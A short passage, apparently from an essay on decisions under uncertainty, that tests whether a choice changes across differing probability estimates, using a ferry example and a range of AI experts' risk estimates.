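The wording of the list could decide this choice, because some versions gave 21% and others 26% or 31%. But if the earlier ferry cost $10 extra, it would be worth taking at any of these figures. If it cost $50 extra, it wouldn't be worth taking even at 46%, the sum of the separate judgments. A decision-maker can therefore try several reasonable lists to see whether the choice changes.

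The same test works with the AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12%. A precaution that would remove the whole risk is worth taking at both ends of the range if it costs 0.1% of the loss it would prevent, and at neither end if it costs 20%. If it costs 2%, whether it is worth taking depends on which experts are right, and we can't tell that from their track records.
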